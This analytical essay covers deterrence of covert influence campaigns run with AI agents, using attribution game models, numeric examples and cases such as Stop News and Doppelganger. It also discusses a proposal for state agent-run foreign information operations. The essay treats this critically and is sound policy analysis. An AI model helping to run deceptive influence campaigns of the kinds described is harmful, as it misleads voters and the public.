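When a government names the ministry behind a covert campaign, it usually hopes to discourage that ministry, or another state that is watching, from running the next one. In 2017, the political scientist Joseph Nye defined deterrence as dissuading people from doing something by making them believe they will lose more by it than they expect to gain. Deterrence by punishment threatens consequences afterward, such as sanctions or criminal charges, so it requires knowing whom to punish. Deterrence by denial makes the operation less likely to succeed. For example, a platform can make fake accounts hardly worth creating by removing them within an hour, even if it doesn't know who created them.

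### The basic calculation

In the simplest version of the theory, the threat of punishment deters an operator if

probability of correct blame × penalty > benefit − cost of the operation.

Suppose the ministry in the port case values the campaign at 10 and would suffer a penalty of 20 if the coastal country correctly blamed it (the numbers here are invented). If people run the campaign at a cost of 6, the ministry stands to gain 4, and any chance of blame above 20% deters it. If AI agents cut the cost to 1, it stands to gain 9, and the chance must exceed 45%. Automation therefore makes deterrence harder even if investigators have as much evidence as before.

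The benefit matters just as much. If the agents' posts persuade almost nobody and the campaign is worth only 2, a 5% chance of blame would be enough to deter it. But the ministry acts on the benefit it expects, which operators have good reason to exaggerate. The Russian operators in Latin America took credit for events they had nothing to do with, which in effect made them harder to deter.

The formula uses the whole probability of blame, but only the added risk should influence the decision. If the ministry faces a 50% chance of punishment when it runs a campaign and a 20% chance when it does nothing, because people suspect it of everything, then the campaign adds only 30 percentage points of risk. The added expected penalty is 6, which is less than the gain of 9. Blaming the usual suspect on weak evidence therefore weakens deterrence, because it raises the suspect's risk of punishment even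 when it does nothing.

The formula also treats a 45% chance of losing 20 and a 90% chance of losing 10 as equal deterrents. Nagin, in *Deterrence*, concludes from research on crime that the certainty of apprehension deters people more than the severity of the punishment. Ministries differ from individual criminals, but if his finding applies to them too, a modest penalty that is nearly always imposed would deter them more than a severe one that rarely is.

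The ministry also has to guess its chance of being caught. As Nye points out, an attacker can deny everything but can't be sure how good the other side's forensics and intelligence are. That uncertainty may deter a cautious official even when the investigators have no evidence, though it may not deter a reckless one whom they could easily catch.

Finally, the penalty may fall on somebody else. If the coastal country can prove only that the marketing firm ran the accounts, it will penalize the firm while the ministry still benefits from the operation.

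### Several suspects and one unclear signal

The basic calculation assumes a single operator, which the victim either catches or does not. In *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky (2020) built a model with several possible attackers, in which the victim may punish the wrong one. They had cyberattacks in mind, but very little of the mathematics depends on that.

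In the model's first stage, at most one suspect gets an opportunity to attack. That suspect knows how much it would gain and attacks if the gain outweighs the added risk of retaliation. In the second stage, the victim sees a signal, which stands for all its evidence, and decides whom to retaliate against, if anyone. The victim gets some satisfaction from retaliating against the guilty party but is worse off if it retaliates against an innocent one, so it retaliates only when its confidence in a suspect's guilt passes a threshold. It calculates that confidence using Bayes' rule, based on the evidence and how often each suspect tends to attack.

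The victim can make three kinds of mistake, and Baliga and colleagues give a real example of each. In a detection failure, it doesn't notice the attack, as when Iran blamed faulty parts and bad engineering for the damage from the Stuxnet worm. In a misidentification, it blames the wrong party. In 1998 the US Defense Department attributed intrusions into its networks to Iraq and sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the intruders were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. In a false alarm, it believes there was an attack when there wasn't. In 2018 the Democratic National Committee reported an apparent Russian attempt to hack its voter database, which turned out to be a test by hackers working for the party's Michigan branch.

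The most important result is that one suspect's aggression emboldens the others. Suppose the coastal country retaliates only when it is at least 75% sure, and finds a campaign whose traces point to state B. Such traces appear in 60% of B's campaigns and in 15% of state A's. If A and B run campaigns equally often, the probability that B is responsible is 60 / (60 + 15), or 80%, so the country retaliates. If A becomes twice as active, the probability falls to 60 / (60 + 30), or 67%. The country no longer retaliates, even though B's behavior and traces have not changed. B can then run more campaigns with less risk of retaliation.

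This spiral ends because suspicion depends on how active each suspect is relative to the others. If B doubled its activity too, the probability would return to 80%. Baliga and colleagues prove that the model always settles at a single equilibrium.

A victim therefore can't deter its adversaries one at a time. Wolitzky told MIT News that a victim whose first instinct after every attack was to retaliate against Russia and China would let North Korea and Iran attack with impunity. The same habit would be risky with influence operations, where many people assume Russia is responsible before looking at any evidence.

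The real-world evidence for this mechanism is weaker than the mathematical argument. Baliga and colleagues cite Russia's attack on the 2018 Winter Olympics, which contained a forged clue pointing to North Korea, and the Russian group Turla's use of Iranian tools. They infer that the reputations of North Korea and Iran made Russia bolder. The Olympic attack fits that inference, but Turla may simply have wanted the tools and the intelligence. Neither case establishes that Russia would have attacked less if North Korea and Iran had been less active.

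### Which improvements in attribution help

In the model, four kinds of improvement in attribution always strengthen deterrence, and two can weaken it. The examples in the last column apply these results to influence operations.

| Change | Effect on deterrence | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting more operations whose operators can always be identified correctly | Stronger | Finding payments that lead to a single sponsor |
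| Missing an operation that would otherwise have misled investigators about its operator | Stronger | Ignoring a slogan that several states use |
| Fewer false alarms | Stronger | Recognizing spam networks and real union members |
| Detecting more operations of every kind, with identification no better or worse | Stronger | More staff looking for fake accounts |
| Detecting more operations whose operators are especially hard to identify | Can be weaker | Spotting agent-run accounts that could be anyone's |
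| Refining evidence that was already enough to trigger retaliation | Can be weaker | Looking for an instruction file when login records would have been enough |

Baliga and colleagues illustrate the danger of detecting operations that are hard to attribute with a hypothetical case in which Iran is attacked and suspects Israel and Saudi Arabia. Iran retaliates only if it is more than 75% sure who attacked. At first it misses a third of all attacks. Of those it detects, all the Israeli attacks look Israeli, while half of the Saudi attacks look Saudi and half look Israeli. Any attack that looks Saudi must therefore be Saudi, so Iran retaliates.

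Then Iran learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but they look Saudi. An attack that looks Saudi now has only about a 38% chance of being Saudi, so Iran stops retaliating after those. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, which lowers Iran's confidence that an Israeli-looking attack is Israeli from 76% to 62%. Iran stops retaliating after those as well, so it no longer deters any attacks, even though it detects more of them than before.

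The other danger is that new evidence can lead to more attacks even when there is only one suspect. In this example, an attack produces suspicious evidence three times out of four, and a day without an attack produces the same evidence one time in four. The attacker strikes at a quarter of its opportunities. Then the victim discovers a snippet of code that only this attacker uses, and finds it in a quarter of attacks. When the victim sees the old kind of evidence without the snippet, it begins to suspect a false alarm and retaliates half as often as before. The attacker then strikes at a third of its opportunities instead of a quarter.

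Something similar could happen with agent-run campaigns. If a few investigators seize servers and publish instruction files that name the sponsor, journalists and allied governments may come to expect such a file every time. They may then see an accusation based on shared devices and a payment as weak, even though it would have satisfied them a year earlier. An operator that keeps its files hidden would then be safer than before.

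Both bad results depend on attackers knowing roughly what the victim can detect. Baliga and colleagues acknowledge that an improvement the attackers don't know about can only help the victim. They also chose the numbers in their examples to show that the effect is possible, so we can't use the examples to judge how common it is. A ministry that barely thinks about getting caught won't respond to small changes in the odds.

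In the model, adding a more damaging form of retaliation always strengthens deterrence, but adding a milder one can weaken it, because the victim may use the milder option in place of a harsher one. For example, a government that can issue a stern statement may do only that.

A victim also does better if it can commit in advance to retaliating more than it will want to after an attack. But when the evidence is especially ambiguous, the best policy may be to retaliate less often. The victim should direct its extra threats at the suspects most likely to be deterred by them, who may not be the most aggressive. *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling* (Welburn, Grana and Schwindt, 2022) adds that a victim can sometimes deter attacks by signaling its ability to retaliate, even if the attacker can't verify the signal.

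### When a victim does better to say nothing

Baliga and colleagues assume that the victim would want to punish the culprit if it could identify it. Edwards, Furnas and colleagues (2017), in *Strategic aspects of cyberattack, attribution, and blame*, drop that assumption. In their "blame game", an attacker decides whether to attack, and the victim then decides whether to blame it. The attacker is called vulnerable if blame would hurt it. A knowledgeable victim can tell whether the attacker is vulnerable, but a less knowledgeable one has to guess.

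A knowledgeable victim always blames a vulnerable attacker. If the attacker is invulnerable, the victim weighs the harm of looking passive against the harm of making an accusation it can't back up with retaliation. When Israel bombed a nuclear facility that Syria was building, Syria didn't immediately acknowledge the attack, let alone name Israel. Edwards and colleagues think Syria probably knew who had done it, but complaining without retaliating would only have made the government look weak.

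A victim that has to guess should blame the attacker if the probability that the attacker is vulnerable exceeds

(C − n) / (g + C),

where C is the cost of blaming an attacker that blame can't hurt, n is the cost of staying silent, and g is the gain from blaming one that it can. With C at 10, n at 2 and g at 6, the threshold is 50%. If newspapers are furious about the fake dockworkers and silence costs 6, the threshold falls to 25%. Public anger can therefore push a government into an accusation that does nothing to deter anyone. Edwards and colleagues see something like this in late 2016, when the US government publicly blamed Russia for the stolen Democratic emails. President Obama himself doubted that public shaming would have much effect on Vladimir Putin's government.

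From this they draw the surprising conclusion that a victim rarely benefits from improving its own attribution. It does better to reduce the attacker's gain or increase the attacker's loss from blame. That seems too strong, even within their own game. A vulnerable attacker facing a hesitant victim holds back if it believes the probability that the victim is knowledgeable exceeds the attacker's gain divided by its loss from blame. For the ministry, with a gain of 9 and a penalty of 20, that threshold is 45%, the same as in the basic calculation. The coastal country could push the ministry's estimate above 45% by visibly getting better at attribution.

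Better attribution won't deter an attacker that blame can't harm. The staff of the Social Design Agency, the Moscow company behind Doppelganger, work in a country that is unlikely to punish them, for an employer that is already under sanctions. An advertising agency in France or a software company in Istanbul has more to lose from being blamed.

### Where agent-run campaigns fall

Jon Lindsay, in *Tipping the Scales*, argues that attribution gets easier as the stakes rise. A hacker who wants to shut down a power grid needs a long, complicated operation that offers more chances to leave evidence, and the victim will spend almost anything to find out who did it. Someone who defaces a website leaves little evidence, and hardly anyone will investigate. He concludes, in a line Nye quotes, that "deterrence works where it is needed most, yet it usually fails everywhere else". For lower-value targets,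 Lindsay thinks defense is the better investment.

Deterrence fails against most agent-run influence campaigns. They are cheap, they go on for months, and no single post does enough harm to justify a major investigation. The ones the New York Times described in 2026 were also crude. But if agents sent thousands of voters to the polls on the wrong day in a close election, intelligence agencies would investigate as thoroughly as they could. So the threat of punishment may limit how much damage sponsors are willing to do, without reducing how many campaigns they run.

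A government could try to get around this by adding small campaigns together. If it has a 5% chance of tracing each campaign to its sponsor, and a sponsor runs 20, the chance of tracing at least one is about 64%, assuming the chances are independent. But proof of one small campaign justifies only a small penalty. To punish the sponsor for all 20, the government would have to link the other 19 to the one it traced, perhaps through a shared instruction file. RUSI's *Rethinking Cyber Deterrence in a Multipolar World* recommends thinking of deterrence as a continuum of prevention and response that accumulates over time. The paper is mainly about attacks on essential services, but this approach suits continuous campaigns better than waiting for one bad enough to punish.

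Even successful attribution may take too long to deter. Deterrence requires a timely, clear and proportionate response, according to *Extending the ‘Attribution Problem’*, which uses Russia's interference in the 2016 US election as one of its cases. Analysts may know who attacked and still struggle to judge how culpable the attacker is, because an operation can have several stages and more than one purpose. When the operation uses AI agents, analysts also have to work out what the operator told them to do.

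Nye is more hopeful, partly because he counts entanglement and norms as deterrence, along with punishment and denial. A state is entangled if its own attack would damage something it depends on. When Chinese officers proposed selling dollars to punish the United States for arms sales to Taiwan, China's central bank objected that China would suffer large losses too, and the government agreed. Nobody had to threaten retaliation, so the deterrence didn't depend on attribution.

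Entanglement probably does little to prevent influence operations. If China crippled the American economy with a cyberattack, it would lose a major customer, but a campaign using 300 fake dockworkers doesn't disrupt trade by itself. It might do so only if it were exposed and the coastal country's voters turned against the neighbor's companies.

Norms deter states because breaking a widely accepted rule, such as the one against using chemical weapons, damages a state's reputation. For this to work, other states need at least some idea of who broke the rule. In computer security, Nye prefers taboos against certain targets to bans on certain tools, since the same program can be harmless or malicious depending on who is using it. The same is true of AI agents. A rule against deceiving foreign voters about how or when to vote would be much easier to agree on than a rule against automated persuasion,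 and violations would be easier to recognize.

### What operators did after exposure

The best evidence that naming and threatening a state can change its behavior comes from hacking. In 2014 the United States charged five Chinese military hackers with stealing trade secrets. The charges at first seemed to backfire, because China boycotted a joint committee on cybersecurity. But in the summer of 2015 American officials signaled that they were considering sanctions, and in September President Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. China had previously refused to distinguish such theft from other spying.

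Nye credits both the threat of sanctions and the embarrassment, but is sure only that China's stated policy changed. Security firms did report fewer Chinese intrusions into American companies. Edwards and colleagues mention that decline as a possible sign that China was vulnerable to blame, but elsewhere suggest the indictments had little effect on its government. Whatever caused the decline, the same might not happen with influence operations. The United States could say exactly what it wanted China to stop doing, and had a great deal of trade to threaten. Governments have no comparable agreement on which covert messages are unacceptable.

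The 2016 election shows how hard it is to tell whether a threat worked. Obama reportedly warned Putin in September, and his administration sent another warning over a special hotline eight days before the vote. Russian hacking seemed to slow down, and the administration called this a success for deterrence. Critics replied that the Russians had already achieved their main goals, which would also explain the slowdown.

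For influence operations, the record after exposure looks worse.

| Operation | Response | What its operators did next |
|---|---|---|
| Stop News | Account bans and public reports in 2024 | Returned with the same fake outlets and new methods |
| Doppelganger | Exposure from 2022, then sanctions and website seizures | Continued into 2026, partly through smaller campaigns that looked different |
| Endless Mayfly | Account removals from 2018 | Kept returning for years, and moved its websites to new servers |
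| The Benin network | Page removals in late 2024 | Returned with fake accounts and hid their locations |
| Internet Research Agency | Years of exposure | Closed in 2023, but Politology is reportedly a successor to its founder's operations |

Stop News is the most useful of these because OpenAI described it both before and after its exposure. In October 2024 the company exposed the operation, which posed as news outlets in Africa and Britain. A year later it reported that the operators were using its models again. They had nearly stopped generating images, which had been unusually common in the first campaign. VIGINUM also noticed the change and dated it to the publication of OpenAI's and Meta's reports. The operators now wrote more text and made videos with an AI-generated newsreader. Exposure had evidently led them to change their methods, but not to stop. They still praised Russia's role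 in Africa and criticized France's, and they still used the models to write ads for online gambling on the side.

OpenAI also lowered its rating of the operation's impact from Category 3 to Category 2 on the Breakout Scale, but this doesn't show that exposure reduced its reach. The original rating was based largely on "information partnerships" with British websites. Researchers later found that the operators had probably exploited technical flaws to put their content on those sites without the owners' knowledge, so the operation had been less successful than it first appeared.

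Its audience in 2025 was small. The main X account had 172 followers, and none of its posts got more than four retweets. The YouTube channel did better, with about 255,000 views across 50 videos, though OpenAI found no sign that anyone had shared them further. Without comparable figures from 2024, nobody can say how much the bans contributed to the operation's small audience.

Removal reduces an operation's reach even if it deters nobody. When Meta took down the French and Spanish pages that promoted Russian interests, their followers stopped seeing the posts. The operators would have to build a new audience. If AI agents can do that work, the setback will be shorter.

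All of this evidence is biased toward cases where deterrence failed. Researchers notice operators who come back, but they have little to report about an operator who gives up, and even less about a ministry that considered a campaign and decided against it. An operator that seems to have stopped may also have only become harder to recognize. The published cases are therefore good evidence that exposure and sanctions often fail to stop committed operators, especially those protected by a state, but poor evidence of how many others were deterred.

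### Responses that don't need a sponsor's name

Denial makes a campaign less worthwhile, which lowers the chance of blame needed to deter it. With agents doing the work, the port campaign was worth 10 and cost 1, so deterring it required a 45% chance of blame. If the platform removes accounts fast enough to halve the benefit, the required chance drops to 20%. If it also makes usable accounts so scarce that the campaign costs 5, the ministry has nothing to gain, and no threat is necessary.

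Platforms can already raise the price of accounts. Only about a tenth of the accounts IntelEye bought worked, so each working account cost about ten times what the seller charged, although the platforms may not have caused all the failures. A platform can also act on weaker evidence than a government. If it removes a real dockworker's account by mistake, it can restore the account the next day, whereas mistaken sanctions are hard to undo and may cause a diplomatic crisis.

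An operator who can replace accounts automatically has little reason to stop when a platform removes them. Removal may work better as protection than as deterrence, so a platform that keeps removing the same operator's accounts hasn't necessarily failed.

Other companies can withdraw the services an operation relies on. A model provider can ban the user, and a hosting company can close the websites. But the operators of Stop News made their videos with other companies' tools, and no company can cut off an open-weight model that somebody has already downloaded. Nye mentions that publishing hackers' code, so that everyone can defend against it, punishes them without requiring attribution. Publishing an influence operation's domains and server addresses has a similar effect, though these are much easier to replace than a secret flaw in widely used software.

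Action against vendors requires the operator's name but not the sponsor's, and investigators find the operator far more often. If the marketing firm faces a 30% chance of losing business worth 10 by taking the port job, it would want to charge at least 3 more. The ministry's cost would rise from 1 to 4, and the chance of blame needed to deter it would fall from 45% to 30%, even though nobody had identified the ministry. Meta's ban on Digited Consulting, the firm behind the Benin network, was a penalty of this kind. The approach works best on firms that have legitimate clients to lose. It doesn't work if the ministry downloads a model and runs the agents itself.

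The coastal country could also threaten the campaign's goal by announcing that it will postpone the vote if anyone runs a covert campaign for the lease. Everyone who wants the lease would then have a reason to avoid such a campaign, and the government wouldn't need to find out who ran it. But opponents of the lease would have a reason to fake one.

Governments can also disrupt an influence operation directly. Nye (2019) reports that American officials acknowledged using offensive cyber operations to stop Russian disruption of the 2018 congressional election, though the evidence that this worked is the officials' own account. A government attacking in this way needs a good idea of whose computers to target, but not proof that would satisfy a court. Interrupting one campaign doesn't necessarily discourage the next.

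### A proposal to run agents in return

Some people would rather compete in influence operations than deter them. In *Channeling Augustus*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, Erol Yayboke argues that the United States underuses AI for its own information operations. He thinks commentators have paid too much attention to content and too little to whom it reaches and when. In his plan, teams of AI agents would map a foreign country's online life, including which sources matter there and what people are talking about. After human users checked the list of sources, other agents would follow those sources, summarize them for commanders, and suggest where and when to release a message, which the agents could also write.

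Yayboke argues that the United States shouldn't use these tools on its own population, that the content should never encourage harm to civilians, and that people should have control at several points. Within those limits, he writes that the country "does not have to play fair" against foreign targets who don't restrain their own operations. He is also chief operating officer of FilterLabs.AI, which may give him a commercial interest in the subject.

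He barely discusses deterrence, but the deterrence argument for his proposal is better than he makes it. China, Russia and Iran censor the internet heavily, which suggests that their governments fear what their citizens might read. A threat to reach those citizens could therefore worry a government that doesn't care about sanctions. But a threat deters only if the other side can avoid the harm by behaving well. If the United States runs agents in Russia regardless of what Russia does, Russia gains nothing by stopping its own influence operations.

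Yayboke doesn't discuss how such operations would affect international norms. Edwards and colleagues, writing about hacking, point out that a country may hesitate to answer an attack in kind because doing so makes that type of attack look legitimate. The United States would have trouble campaigning for a rule against agent-run deception while practicing it. Judging from Baliga and colleagues' model, such operations could also weaken deterrence. If the United States becomes another plausible suspect whenever a covert network appears in a third country, that country will be less sure that Russia or Iran was responsible, and Russia and Iran will have less to fear from running the next one.

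Yayboke leaves open whether the messages would carry an American label, and much depends on that. If agents helped the United States decide what to say to Iranians under its own name, that would be ordinary public diplomacy with better research. If they posed as Iranians, Tehran could truthfully accuse Washington of doing the same thing the next time Washington accused it of using fake American personas.
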